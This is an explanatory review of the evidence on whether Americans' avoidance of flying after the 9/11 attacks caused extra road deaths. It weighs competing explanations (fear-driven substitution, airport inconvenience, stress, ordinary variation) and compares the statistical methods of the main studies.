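# Did fear of flying after 9/11 cause extra road deaths? The later evidence

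## The original finding and the explanations that compete with it

On 11 September 2001, terrorists hijacked four airliners in the United States and killed some 3,000 people. In the months that followed, Americans flew much less, and more of them died on the road. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, argued in 2004 and 2006 that road deaths rose because people who were afraid to fly drove instead, which is more dangerous over long distances. He estimated that this caused about 1,600 deaths in twelve months. Later estimates differ widely, and researchers still disagree about the cause.

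The argument begins with what psychologists call a dread risk, a low-probability event that kills many people at once, such as a plane hijacking. People try much harder to avoid such events than to avoid dangers that kill as many people a few at a time. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, contrasts the hijackings with preventable medical errors, which by the estimates he cites kill 44,000 to 98,000 hospital patients a year in the United States, yet few people avoid hospitals because of them. He considers several reasons for the difference. Evolution may have prepared humans to learn this kind of fear from a single experience, since a small band of hunter-gatherers might not have survived the sudden loss of many members. People may simply not know the odds, or they may feel safer when they are in control. He finds none of these explanations sufficient. Control, for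 example, doesn't explain why front-seat passengers are seldom afraid. His argument requires only that people avoid dread risks, whatever the reason.

His claim, which he calls the dread hypothesis, is that Americans flew less after the attacks, drove some of the miles they would otherwise have flown (substitution), and more of them died on the road as a result.

### The forecast and the comparison of risks

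David Myers, a psychologist at Hope College in Michigan, had published the idea within three months of the attacks, in *Do We Fear the Right Things?* (2001). He estimated that if Americans flew 20% less and drove half of the miles they would have flown, they would spend 2% more time in motor vehicles and about 800 more people would die in the following year. That is about 2% of the roughly 42,000 people who die on American roads each year.

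The forecast depends on how much safer flying is than driving. Myers used a rate per mile. In the late 1990s, the American death rate for each mile travelled by road was 37 times the rate for commercial flying. A rate per mile is a rough guide because a flight's length hardly affects its danger. Sivak and Flannagan (2003), in *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks*, cite a Boeing study in which 95% of airline deaths worldwide happened during takeoff and climb or during descent and landing. They therefore calculated the risk per flight. Between 1992 and 2001, 433 passengers died on ten major US airlines, including those on the hijacked planes. The airlines made about 54 million nonstop flights in that period, with an average of 102 passengers, so the risk was about 79 deaths per billion passenger flights.

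They based the driving risk on rural interstates, the long-distance motorways outside towns, which are both the safest roads and the most likely substitute for a flight. Drivers there died at a rate of 4.4 per billion kilometres. Dividing the risk of a flight by this rate gives the distance at which the two risks are equal, only 18 kilometres. Driving the length of an average nonstop flight, 1,157 kilometres, was about 65 times as risky as flying it. Terrorists would have had to repeat the hijackings about once a month for ten years to make flying as dangerous as driving.

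So if people did switch, some of them almost certainly died of it. How many depends on how many switched.

### The two counts

In his first test, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), Gigerenzer looked for excess road deaths from October to December 2001, meaning deaths above the number expected had the attacks not happened. His baseline, or estimate of the expected number, was the average for the same months from 1996 to 2000. Deaths exceeded this baseline by 353, according to Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*. Gigerenzer compared this with the 256 passengers who, by his count, died on the four planes. Other counts range from 232 passengers, in Sivak and Flannagan, to 266 passengers and crew, in Myers, all lower than the excess road deaths.

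The 2006 paper examined all three links over a longer period. The fall in flying is the best documented. Airlines' passenger miles in October, November and December 2001 were 20%, 17% and 12% lower than in the same months of 2000.

For driving Gigerenzer used vehicle miles travelled, the official estimate of all miles driven on a set of roads in a given period. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), in *Traffic Volume Trends*, derives the monthly figures from hourly counts at about 5,000 sites and readjusts them every year. He reasoned that if people were driving instead of flying, the increase should start suddenly after the attacks, should be absent before them, and should fade as the memory faded. It should also be largest on rural interstates. These are the changes he reported, each against the same months a year earlier:

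| Period | All roads | Rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January–August 2001 | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October–December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January–March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April–September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002–March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

The pattern fits, and Gigerenzer concluded that traffic returned to normal after twelve months. But the last row compares the second winter after the attacks with the first, when traffic was already high. Growth of 0.5% on top of the earlier rise leaves traffic on all roads about 3.5% above its level two years before, whereas growth at the pace of early 2001 would have left it about 1.8% above. The growth rate returned to normal, but the number of miles driven stayed high, which fits poorly with an explanation in which people go back to flying as their fear fades.

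Officials also revised the mileage figures. FHWA treated its 2002 data as preliminary until late 2003, and its later archive gives increases on all roads of 2.6%, 3.7% and 1.4% for January, February and March 2002, a little below Gigerenzer's 3.1% for the quarter. For rural interstates the archive gives 3.1%, 4.7% and 3.9%, slightly above his 3.7%. These changes are small, but the effect in question is only a few per cent. Whether driving grew faster than usual at all was later disputed.

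The death counts are more reliable than the mileage estimates because they have no sampling error. They come from the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), a census in which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has recorded every crash since 1975 that involved a motor vehicle on a public road and killed someone within 30 days.

Gigerenzer again used the average of 1996 to 2000 as his baseline. It was a reliable baseline because fatal crashes in those years followed a steady seasonal pattern, rising from about 2,500 in February to 3,500 in August. For any given month, the year furthest from the average typically differed from it by about 115 crashes. From January to August 2001, crashes averaged only nine a month above the baseline. From October 2001 to September 2002, they were above the baseline every month, and in most months above the highest value of the previous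 five years. The excess was largest in January and March 2002, and crashes returned to the baseline after September 2002.

He subtracted the nine extra crashes a month that predated the attacks. That left 317 excess fatal crashes in the last three months of 2001 and 1,188 in the first nine months of 2002, a total of 1,505. At an average of 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that is about 1,595 deaths.

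Gigerenzer's excess is twice what Myers had forecast, and more than the extra driving can easily explain. Over the twelve months, traffic on all roads grew about two percentage points faster than it had before the attacks. The country had 42,119 road deaths in 2001, so 2% more driving would have added about 840 if the risk per mile had stayed the same. Gigerenzer's excess is nearly 4% of the 2001 total. Either driving became more dangerous per mile, or the extra miles were driven on more dangerous roads or by more dangerous drivers, or the baseline for expected deaths was too low.

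### What nobody observed

Gigerenzer wrote that "there is no record" of decisions to drive instead of fly. He called his total an estimate because a study without an experiment cannot rule out every other cause. His evidence is that three national data series moved in the direction his explanation implies, at about the right time.

In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, a comment on the 2004 paper, Oliver Kuss objected to this step. The ecological fallacy means wrongly inferring what individuals did from figures for whole groups or regions. Flights can fall while traffic and road deaths rise in the same quarter, even if none of the people who died had cancelled a flight. Kuss held that only an analysis of the individual deaths could settle the question. His objection applies to Gigerenzer's description of the 1,595 excess deaths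 as those of people trying to avoid the risk of flying, not to the excess itself.

Neither paper reported a test of statistical significance, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one found. Ayton, Murray and Hampton note this omission for both the deaths and the miles driven in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (2019).

### Four explanations

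Gigerenzer's own explanation is that people drove instead of flying because they were afraid. It is appealing because one motive accounts for the empty planes, the busier interstates and the deaths. It also makes the fairly strict prediction that if calm, ordinary drivers merely drive more, deaths per mile (road deaths divided by vehicle miles travelled) should stay about the same. They might even dip, because the added miles would be mostly on the safest roads.

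People may also have switched to driving because airports became slower, rather than out of fear. In spring 2001 travellers arrived on average 82 minutes before departure; after the attacks airlines told them to come as much as two hours ahead, even for domestic flights. Hand searches at the gate followed, and by the end of 2002 the government had to screen all checked baggage. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), in *Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures on the Demand for Air Travel*, measured how baggage screening affected demand. Airports introduced it on different dates, so the researchers could compare airports that already had it with those that did not. As a check, they used connecting passengers, who do not pass through security when they change planes.

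Baggage screening cut the number of passengers starting their journey at an airport by about 6%, and by about 9% at the fifty busiest airports. On trips of under 500 miles from those fifty, where driving is a realistic alternative, the drop was about 16%. The number of connecting passengers did not change. By the study's own rough calculation, more than 100 of the travellers who drove instead died on the road.

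Fear and inconvenience are hard to tell apart in the totals. Brian Pearce, of the airlines' trade association IATA, described a large fall in US air travel that lasted four to five months and a smaller one that persisted, which he thought could reflect either. But fear should be strongest at the start, whereas the burden of screening grew through 2002 and did not go away. An effect of inconvenience should therefore last beyond September 2002, when the excess road deaths Gigerenzer found ended.

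The stress hypothesis holds that distress after the attacks made people drive worse, so deaths would have risen even if nobody drove an extra mile. Psychologists at the University of Minnesota, including Alexander Rothman, proposed it in 2009. The Association for Psychological Science's *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* explains that earlier research had found that the people who lived closest to the attacks were the most distressed, and that stress affects everyday behaviour such as driving. If the hypothesis is right, the extra deaths should cluster near the attacks. Ayton and colleagues point out that the difference between the two explanations matters for prevention. Better information about the odds might change the mind of a traveller who chooses to drive out of fear, but stress is involuntary and may call for another kind of help.

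Finally, the excess may owe little or nothing to the attacks. Road deaths vary from year to year, and an excess of 1,505 crashes over twelve months is about 125 a month, close to the largest departures that Gigerenzer found in his calm baseline years. However, all twelve months were above the baseline, which would happen about once in 4,000 tries if each month were an independent coin toss. But months are not independent, because a slow change in traffic or the economy can raise a whole year together. An average of past years is a poor guide when there is such a trend, as Ayton and colleagues argue in defending their own method for London. Gigerenzer's best answer is that crashes were almost exactly at the baseline in the first eight months of 2001, so a trend would have had to start that autumn.

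The four explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Miles driven | Deaths per mile | Type of road | Region | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution out of fear | Up | About the same or slightly down | Mainly rural interstates | Wherever people who had flown could drive | Sudden start, then fading |
| Substitution because airports became slower | Up, mostly on shorter trips | About the same | Mainly routes between cities | Mainly around busy airports | Growing through 2002, then lasting |
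| Stress hypothesis | No rise needed | Up | All roads, local ones included | Strongest near the attacks | Sudden start, fading with the distress |
| Ordinary variation | No particular change | No particular change | No particular pattern | No particular pattern | No break in September 2001 |

More than one of these explanations can be true. A frightened person might drive further and also drive worse, and a traveller put off flying by airport queues in 2002 might have been put off by fear the year before. National totals combine these effects, so the later studies broke the deaths down by road, state and who was in the car.

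## The case that people drove instead of flying

Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, of Cornell University, made the most detailed statistical case that people drove instead of flying. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, published in its final form in 2009, they estimated that travellers' response to the attacks led to 327 road deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in all. The monthly figure is almost three times Gigerenzer's for the same period.

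They used FARS data to count deaths involving non-commercial vehicles, since a lorry driver does not choose between driving and flying. They left out pickup trucks and large utility vehicles, but adding these back made little difference. They then used regression, a statistical method for separating the influences on a quantity, to allow for time trends, weather, road conditions, unemployment and income. New state laws, such as stricter drink-driving rules or higher speed limits, might also have changed the number of deaths. To account for this, they repeated the analysis state by state, with a separate allowance for each state in each year, and the estimated effect grew.

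Commercial vehicles provided another check. Lorries and cars use the same roads in the same weather, so deaths in both should rise in a bad winter. Blalock explained in the Cornell Daily Sun's *Fear of Flying Leads to More Driving Deaths* (2005) that only non-commercial deaths rose. This is good evidence against weather as the cause, but it doesn't rule out something that affected only private drivers. The comparison would also be misleading if freight traffic was shrinking at the same time.

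### What the monthly figure can support

The Cornell model includes a year effect for each calendar year, which accounts for whatever made that whole year more or less deadly than others. It also has a variable for the attacks, which is zero before them and one afterwards. In 2001 this variable takes both values, so the researchers can compare the months before and after the attacks within the same year, after adjusting for season. In 2002 and 2003 it equals one in every month, so they cannot separate an effect of the attacks from the year effect.

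Suppose deaths in 2002 were 200 a month higher than in early 2001. The model would fit equally well if the attacks had added 200 and nothing else had changed, or if the attacks had added 327 and safer cars had prevented 127. The researchers show this in a note, where restricting the attack variable to the last three months of 2001 left the estimate at 327 and raised the year effects for 2002 and 2003 by exactly that amount each.

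The figure of 327 extra deaths a month is based only on October to December 2001. Those three months account for about 980 of the 2,300 deaths in the total. The other 1,300 or so came later, and counting them requires a further assumption about how many people would have died on the roads in 2002 without the attacks.

The estimates also changed between drafts. In March 2005 the Cornell Daily Sun reported 1,200 deaths, from a version that concentrated on the six months after the attacks. In another early version, Blalock and colleagues gave 344 deaths a month and about 2,170 in total. The published monthly figure is 5% lower than in that version, and the total is 6% higher. Neither change is large, but the total rose even though the monthly figure, its best-measured part, fell, so the total clearly depends on something besides the deaths in late 2001.

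### More deaths than the extra driving explains

The Cornell researchers also asked how much of the increase in deaths came from people driving more. They estimated that miles driven rose 4.8% after the attacks and road deaths rose 8.5%. If each extra mile was as dangerous as an average one, more driving accounts for 4.8/8.5 of the extra deaths, or about 185 of the 327 a month. The other 142 or so might be due to stress, more dangerous roads or less experienced drivers.

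The estimate of 185 deaths from extra driving may be too high. The official figures that Gigerenzer used show traffic on all roads growing by 2.8% in those three months, only 1.9 percentage points faster than earlier in the year. Using 1.9% in the same calculation attributes about 73 deaths a month to extra driving and leaves about 254 unexplained. But the mileage totals include commercial vehicles, whose drivers had no reason to drive more, so they may understate the increase in private driving.

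A rough calculation from the number of missing air passengers gives a much lower figure still. The ten major airlines averaged about 46 million passengers a month over the decade to 2001, and passenger miles in late 2001 were about 16% down on the year before. That suggests some 7.5 million fewer passengers a month. By Sivak and Flannagan's figures in American Scientist, driving the length of an average nonstop flight on rural interstates carries a risk of about five deaths per million trips. If every missing passenger had driven that distance, about 38 more people a month would have died.

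This leaves out smaller airlines, more dangerous roads and people killed outside the car, so the true number could be a few times larger. In their 2007 study of airport security, Blalock and colleagues used a rate of fifteen extra road deaths for every million fewer airline passengers, which they had estimated from the relationship between air traffic and road deaths. Even at that rate, 7.5 million fewer passengers a month would mean about 112 extra deaths a month. To reach 327, passenger numbers would have had to fall by about 22 million a month, nearly half of what the major airlines carried.

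People who drove to places they would otherwise have flown to can therefore account for only part of the Cornell estimate. The remaining deaths must have come from some other kind of driving or from worse driving, or the estimate is too high.

### Three counts of the same three months

Sivak and Flannagan found 1,018 more road deaths than expected from October to December 2001, an excess of 9%, according to the University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004). The three estimates for that quarter all use the same national record of fatal crashes, but the highest is nearly three times the lowest.

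| Estimate by | Extra deaths, October–December 2001 | Where the expected number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer | 353 | Average of the same months in 1996–2000 |
| Sivak and Flannagan | 1,018 | Late 2000, adjusted for the change from January–August 2000 to January–August 2001 |
| Blalock and colleagues | About 980 (non-commercial only) | The level of 2001 before the attacks, the usual season, and controls for weather, the economy and trends |

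The gap between the two estimates comes almost wholly from the expected number of deaths, which is 665 lower in Sivak and Flannagan's calculation than in Gigerenzer's. Nobody disputes how many people died. Gigerenzer found that fatal crashes in the first eight months of 2001 were almost exactly at the five-year average, so by that measure there was no downward trend to explain the lower number. A projection from 2000 can then fall so far below the average only if the last quarter of 2000 had unusually few deaths compared with the rest of that year. Anything that made the roads quiet or safe in late 2000 would therefore be included in the estimate of 1,018 as if it were an effect of the attacks. The same caution applies to mileage growth, which Gigerenzer measured against the same months of 2000.

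The Cornell estimate is based on about ten years of data, so it does not depend on one autumn in this way. But it is harder to reconcile with the raw counts. Gigerenzer's corrected figure for the quarter, 317 fatal crashes or about 336 deaths, already allows for the usual season and the level of early 2001. The Cornell model makes nearly the same comparison but gives three times as many deaths. Most of the difference must come from its controls, trends and choice of years. Those adjustments may well be right, since weather and the economy do affect road deaths. Still, the close agreement between 980 and 1,018 is weak confirmation, because the two numbers come from different methods that could be wrong for different reasons.

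An excess of a few hundred deaths appears under all three methods. An excess of a thousand appears only under some of them.

### Who died, and on which roads

Oliver Kuss raised an ecological-fallacy objection in his comment on Gigerenzer's first paper. Both the paper and the comment are titled *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*. Answering the objection would require evidence that the people who died had given up flying, which a better count would not provide.

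Crash records do not show whether a driver chose to drive instead of flying. The closest thing to a record of such choices is the 2001 National Household Travel Survey, which was under way when the attacks happened. About 22,000 people reported on their travel before the attacks and about 38,000 on their travel afterwards. But the earlier group answered between March and September, which includes the summer holidays, and the later group between September and May, which includes Thanksgiving and Christmas. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics warns that season and the economy also affect travel, so the attacks alone cannot account for the differences between the groups.

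Researchers have instead used what the police record about a fatal crash, such as where it happened and where the driver came from. The Cornell researchers reasoned that someone who drives instead of flying will often cross a state line. They found that deaths involving out-of-state drivers rose more than deaths involving in-state drivers. This is the best crash-level evidence for substitution, because there is no obvious reason why a general rise in careless driving or a mild winter would affect visitors more than residents. It is still indirect, because a family that drove to the next state for a holiday may never have intended to fly, and a long drive within Texas or California doesn't count as out-of-state.

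Sivak and Flannagan's breakdown by road type is evidence against the idea that driving instead of flying caused the extra deaths. Urban and rural local roads accounted for 45% of the increase, or about 460 of their 1,018 extra deaths. On rural interstates, where people driving instead of flying should have been most common, traffic was 4% higher than expected, but deaths were only 1% higher. So more people probably did drive long distances, as Gigerenzer had argued, but very few of the extra deaths happened on the roads best suited to those trips.

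Long drives could account for some of the local deaths, because they begin and end on local roads and a family that arrives by car will also use it at its destination. But it would be odd for so many people to die on the short local parts of these trips and so few on the long stretch in between. Pedestrians and cyclists also made up a disproportionate share of the increase, which fits driving in and around towns better than driving between them.

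Sivak and Flannagan thought that many people who gave up flying still travelled by car, but to different places from those they would have flown to. They had found that driver deaths rose no faster than passenger deaths, whereas business travellers driving alone should have added mainly driver deaths. They inferred that families and other groups were taking leisure trips by car, and that many of the missing flights, possibly business ones, were not replaced by car trips. This would explain how an aversion to flying could have led to more deaths on local roads, and how traffic could grow by more than the fall in air passengers would suggest. But this explanation is much harder to test than the original claim, because extra local driving by people who would once have flown looks the same in the crash records as extra local driving by anyone else.

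The road and out-of-state findings can both be true. Deaths among out-of-state drivers could have risen by a larger percentage even if most of the additional deaths occurred close to home. In that case, some people did die because they drove instead of flying, but they account for a minority of the additional deaths.

### A study that found no increase

Deonandan and Backwell (2011), in *Driving deaths and injuries post-9/11*, compared road deaths from 12 to 30 September 2001 with those on the same days in 2000 and 2002. They found no significant rise over 2000. The number of people who died within 30 days of a crash was 2,330 in 2000, 2,295 in 2001 and 2,371 in 2002. They also report more than 5,000 deaths at the scene for the same period in each year, but this cannot be right, because it would imply over 100,000 road deaths a year when the United States had about 42,000.

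Only a large effect would show up in a period this short. If deaths were independent events, chance would typically make two such periods differ by about 70. Gigerenzer's estimate for late 2001 implies about 75 extra deaths in 19 days, which would be nearly impossible to distinguish from chance. The Cornell estimate implies about 207, which should have been visible. The result therefore counts against a large effect that began immediately, but not against a small one or one that began in October. The government also grounded flights for the first three days, and people who had nowhere to go may have stayed at home.

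Deonandan and Backwell found more minor injuries, 1,247 compared with 1,141 the year before, and suggested that extra driving might have caused them. But their data came from FARS, which covers only crashes in which somebody died. The count therefore includes only lightly injured survivors of fatal crashes, a tiny and unusual fraction of all people hurt on the road. The increase might mean that cars were fuller, or it might mean nothing. The researchers made 40 comparisons across the country and selected states, and four were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about two. Their Pennsylvania data also contain the same three numbers in two injury categories, which suggests a copying error.

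Two of their criticisms do not apply to Gigerenzer's analysis. They objected that monthly data include the first eleven days of September, but he began his count in October. They also wrote that he had ignored the seasons, but he compared each month with the same month in earlier years.

### Fear or inconvenience

Even where people did drive instead of flying, fear may not have been the reason. Daniel Simon, one of the Cornell researchers, told the Cornell Daily Sun that the researchers "cannot distinguish at all" between fear and the hassle of security. The assistant manager of a local airport, where departures fell 11% in 2001, attributed the decline to fear and the economy.

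The security changes whose effects researchers have measured best came too late to explain the deaths of late 2001. President Bush signed the law that created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) on 19 November 2001. Airlines had to start matching bags to passengers or screening the bags in January 2002, and federal employees began to replace private passenger screeners at the end of April. Federal baggage screening began at the first of the fifty busiest airports on 10 September 2002, and at many of the others only at the end of December. Blalock and colleagues found that the switch to federal passenger screeners had little effect on the number of passengers, so baggage screening is the more likely of the two to have discouraged flying.

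Their estimate of the road deaths that baggage screening caused therefore covers the last quarter of 2002. They multiplied 3.2 million lost trips by 2.7 boardings per trip and by fifteen deaths per million boardings, which gives about 129. Gigerenzer found that crashes had returned to normal by then, but ordinary variation could easily hide an extra 43 deaths a month. The rate of fifteen comes from the researchers' own earlier work on road deaths after the attacks, so the estimate is not independent evidence that people drove instead of flying.

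Later accounts give a larger number. In *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (2013), the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes an essay that cites the Cornell work for 500 or more extra road deaths a year. Four quarters at 129 deaths each would total 516, but Blalock and colleagues wrote that they could not measure the effect beyond early 2003, and they expected passengers to return as airports became better at screening.

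Early arrivals and gate searches, by contrast, began at once. *An assessment of the impacts of inspection time* puts the average inspection immediately after the attacks at about two hours. In a simulation of travellers' choices on selected routes, airlines had about 32% of the market when inspections took that long and 49% when they took ten minutes. Rossiter and Dresner (2004), in *The impact of the September 11th security fee and passenger wait time*, concluded that delays probably diverted more travellers to the road, and caused more road deaths, than the new security fee did. The fee was $2.50 per boarding, up to $5 each way.

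Longer waits alone could have reduced flying by 8% to 12% in late 2001, at least half of the average fall. Blalock and colleagues valued an hour of a traveller's time at about $25 and the full cost of a typical one-way journey, including time, at $330. Before the attacks, passengers arrived 82 minutes ahead on average, so arriving two hours ahead added 38 minutes, worth about $16 or 4.8% of the journey's cost. Earlier research suggested that a 1% rise in cost reduces air travel by 1.6% to 2.5%. The result is a rough upper estimate for the early-arrival rule, since not everyone will have come the full two hours ahead, but it leaves out the effect of searches at the gate.

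Researchers can't separate the effect of airport delays from that of fear by comparing airports, as the Cornell researchers did for baggage screening, because the delays began everywhere at the same time as the fear. Timing doesn't separate them cleanly either. If queues were worst in the first weeks and then shortened, inconvenience would also produce a sudden drop in flying followed by a recovery. The road deaths of late 2001 are therefore consistent with some people driving instead of flying, but they don't show that fear was the reason.

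## The case that stress made driving worse, and the state-by-state reply

Americans should have driven more than usual in late 2001, whether they gave up flying out of fear or because of airport delays. In 2009 Su, Rothman and colleagues, the Minnesota psychologists who proposed the stress hypothesis, argued that Americans had not driven more.

Gigerenzer's first paper reported that traffic in the last three months of 2001 was 2.9% higher than in the same months of 2000, compared with growth of only 0.9% earlier in the year. But as Ayton and colleagues explain in their account of the Minnesota study, monthly traffic between 1970 and 2004 was on average 2.91% higher than in the same month a year before, so by that standard the growth in late 2001 was normal.

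Su and colleagues then compared the last three months of 2001 with the same months of 1999 and 2000. Flying had fallen significantly, but driving had not risen significantly. Road deaths nationwide were somewhat higher, but not significantly.

When the researchers divided the country into three regions, they found a significant rise in deaths only in the Northeast, where driving had not increased significantly. Deaths also rose significantly in New York State considered on its own, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Fatal crashes in which police cited someone for alcohol or drugs also increased only in the Northeast. The association describes a "100 percentage point increase" in the rate of such crashes compared with the previous year, which presumably means the rate doubled.

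The stress hypothesis explains several facts that a switch from flying to driving doesn't easily explain. Bad driving can kill people anywhere, which would explain why nearly half of the extra deaths Sivak and Flannagan found were on local roads, and why pedestrians and cyclists were over-represented. Stress could also explain the roughly 142 extra deaths a month that the Cornell researchers could not attribute to more driving.

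### From stress to a fatal crash

The explanation is that people near the attacks were more distressed, and the distress made them drink more or pay less attention, so they drove worse and had more fatal crashes. Su and colleagues had data on crash locations and citations, but nobody had measured the drivers' stress. Their inference from a region to the people who died there is open to the same ecological-fallacy objection that Kuss raised against Gigerenzer.

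The citations are the most direct evidence, because they concern the condition of particular drivers. But they depend on what the police look for and record, and a driver may be drunk for reasons unrelated to terrorism. Independent evidence also links attacks to drinking. The review *Alcohol Use and COVID-19* describes a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, covering 9/11, the Oklahoma City bombing and attacks in Israel and England. The meta-analysis found that people drank more for up to two years afterwards. That makes an increase in drunk driving plausible, though drinking more at home would not make the roads more dangerous.

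The regional comparison also has a statistical weakness. A statistically significant rise in one region and no significant rise in the others doesn't show that the regions differed from each other. The same percentage increase can be significant in a region where deaths are usually steady but not in one where they fluctuate.

### Fatal accidents after attacks in Israel

The effect of terrorism on driving is easier to observe in Israel, because attacks there were frequent. In *Terror Attacks Influence Driving Behavior in Israel* (2004), the sociologists Guy Stecklov, of Hebrew University in Jerusalem, and Joshua Goldstein, of Princeton, analysed traffic and accidents from January 2001 to June 2002. There were 63 attacks in that time, so they could look for a response that recurred after many of them. They adjusted for traffic volume and for the day of the week, since both attacks and accidents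 were more common on Sundays, when the Israeli week begins.

Fatal accidents rose by 35% on the third day after a terror attack, and by 69% after attacks that killed ten or more people, according to the Princeton Weekly Bulletin's *Study offers insight into social impacts of terror attacks* (2005). They returned to normal by the fourth day. Extra driving cannot explain the rise, because the researchers adjusted for traffic and people went out less for a few days after an attack.

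Whether people were driving badly is less clear. Serious non-fatal accidents did not increase, and minor accidents fell on the day after an attack, perhaps because people reported fewer of them. Goldstein told Reuters, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that all kinds of accidents would have increased if people had simply been driving poorly. PsychiatryOnline's *Driving Accidents Up After Terror Attacks* (2004) lists the two explanations the researchers considered. One is a delayed reaction to violence and stress. The other is that some fatal accidents were hidden suicides, since earlier research had found that traffic deaths also rise three days after a well-publicised suicide.

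Stecklov and Goldstein (2010), in *Societal responses to continued endemic terror*, extended the data beyond those eighteen months to 2004. They found that the response persisted after years of violence, with signs that it was coming sooner. If the delay was getting shorter, its match with the three-day delay after suicides is weaker evidence for the suicide explanation.

The Israeli findings make it more credible that terrorism can raise road deaths without any increase in driving. But such a brief effect would be too small to explain the American excess. About 115 people a day died on American roads in 2001, so a 69% rise lasting one day would have killed about 80 more. Even Gigerenzer's estimate for late 2001, the lowest of the three, was 353 extra deaths. For stress to explain that many, it would have had to impair American drivers for weeks, or later alarms would have had to renew it.

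### The reply from fifty states

In 2012, Gigerenzer and his Berlin colleague Wolfgang Gaissmaier answered the Minnesota researchers by comparing the fifty states and Washington, D.C., instead of three large regions. They argued that fear leads to more driving only where people have somewhere to drive and a vehicle to use. The Association for Psychological Science's *Fear and Driving Opportunity Motivated Changes in Driving Behavior After 9/11* describes this as a combination of a motive and an environment that lets people act on it. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer called the environmental part driving opportunity and measured it mainly by the miles of nationally significant highway per inhabitant. These highways make up 4% of American roads but carry 40% of the traffic and 90% of tourist traffic.

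For each state, they calculated how much monthly driving per inhabitant and road deaths per million inhabitants changed between October to December 2000 and the same months of 2001. They then compared both changes with the average yearly change over the five previous years.

| Average monthly change across states | October–December 2001 | Usual change, 1996–2000 | States above their own usual change |
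|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven per inhabitant | +27.2 | +9.9 | 36 of 51 |
| Road deaths per million inhabitants | +1.11 | −0.24 | 39 of 51 |

Both differences were statistically significant, with 95% confidence intervals (ranges that allow for chance variation) of 8.4 to 26.2 extra miles and 0.76 to 1.93 extra deaths per million. From January to August 2001, neither driving nor deaths had risen more than usual.

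To explain why driving rose more in some states than in others, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer used a regression with two predictors, distance from New York City and highway miles per inhabitant. Each predictor's standardised coefficient is how many standard deviations the outcome changes when that predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same. The distance coefficients are given here for closeness to New York, so a positive number means more driving or more deaths in closer states.

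| Predictor | Correlation with extra miles | Coefficient for extra miles, both predictors together | Correlation with extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to New York | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Highway miles per inhabitant | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Extra miles driven | – | – | 0.42 |

Both coefficients are larger than the simple correlations because the two predictors partly mask each other. States near New York tend to have few highway miles per inhabitant, so comparing near and distant states without allowing for roads hides some of the effect of closeness. Together the two predictors accounted for 35% of the variation between states in extra driving. Replacing highway miles with registered cars per inhabitant gave almost the same result. In an analysis that separated rural from urban highways, only the rural miles predicted extra driving, which fits long road trips better than extra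 errands in town.

Deaths tended to rise more in states where driving rose more. The correlation was 0.42, so differences in extra driving accounted for about 18% of the variation between states in extra deaths. Closeness to New York and highway miles had no clear relationship with deaths, and both correlations were practically zero once the researchers allowed for extra driving. This would be expected if roads and fear affected deaths only by getting people to drive more.

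Other causes could produce the same pattern. If a mild autumn followed a harsh one in the sparsely populated northern states, driving and road deaths there would both rise, even without terrorism. One way to check is to test whether highway miles also predicted increases in driving in ordinary autumns. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer reported such a check for the average increases, but not for the differences between states. They did rule out one simple objection, that people in states with many highways already drive more and so add more miles for the same percentage growth. The results barely changed when they measured the increases as percentages.

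### Did Americans drive more than usual?

The two groups reached opposite conclusions about driving partly because the Minnesota test could detect only a very large change. It used nine monthly mileage figures, three from each of three years. It compared differences between years with variation among months within a year, so the ordinary difference between October and December traffic counted as noise.

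Differences between the years accounted for 27% of the variation among those nine numbers. With so few data, chance alone would produce a result at least that large about 39% of the time. Statistical significance by the usual standard would have required about 63%. The fall in flying was large enough to detect even in a small sample, but an increase in driving of two or three per cent could easily be missed.

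Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer put the test's statistical power at 0.23, meaning that it would detect a real effect of the observed size less than one time in four. Calculating power from the observed effect is somewhat circular, since an insignificant result nearly always comes with low power. Even without this calculation, the sample was too small for the Minnesota researchers' failure to find an increase in driving to show that there was none.

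Their argument from the long-run trend doesn't depend on that test and is harder to answer. Driving in late 2001 was no higher than expected from the average growth rate since 1970, 2.91%, but it was about two percentage points higher than expected from the 0.9% growth of early 2001. The long-run average includes decades of population growth and is a poor forecast for a year in which traffic had been growing at less than a third of that rate. Yet growth in early 2001 may have been unusually slow, in which case some recovery was likely anyway. Cheaper petrol or better weather could also have brought people back to the roads.

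Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer's comparison has the advantages of using the same season in recent years and counting miles per inhabitant, which keeps population growth from looking like a change in behaviour. But it relies heavily on the autumn of 2000, which is both the starting point for the 2001 increase and the end point for the usual increase. The usual increase is the average of five yearly changes, which equals the total change from late 1995 to late 2000 divided by five. If Americans drove unusually little in late 2000, the 2001 increase would look too large and the usual increase too small. The normal figures for January to August 2001 do not rule this out, because they cover other months.

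The best evidence of extra driving comes from rural interstates, where traffic grew by 5.2% in late 2001, well above even the long-run average for all roads. With the state comparison, this makes it likely that driving increased, though the size of the increase depends on which growth rate is treated as normal.

### Small states and the national total

The average increase of 27.2 miles weights every state equally, so Wyoming, with about half a million inhabitants, counts as much as California, with more than 34 million. Equal weighting is reasonable for studying why states differed, but the resulting average is a poor measure of how much more the nation drove.

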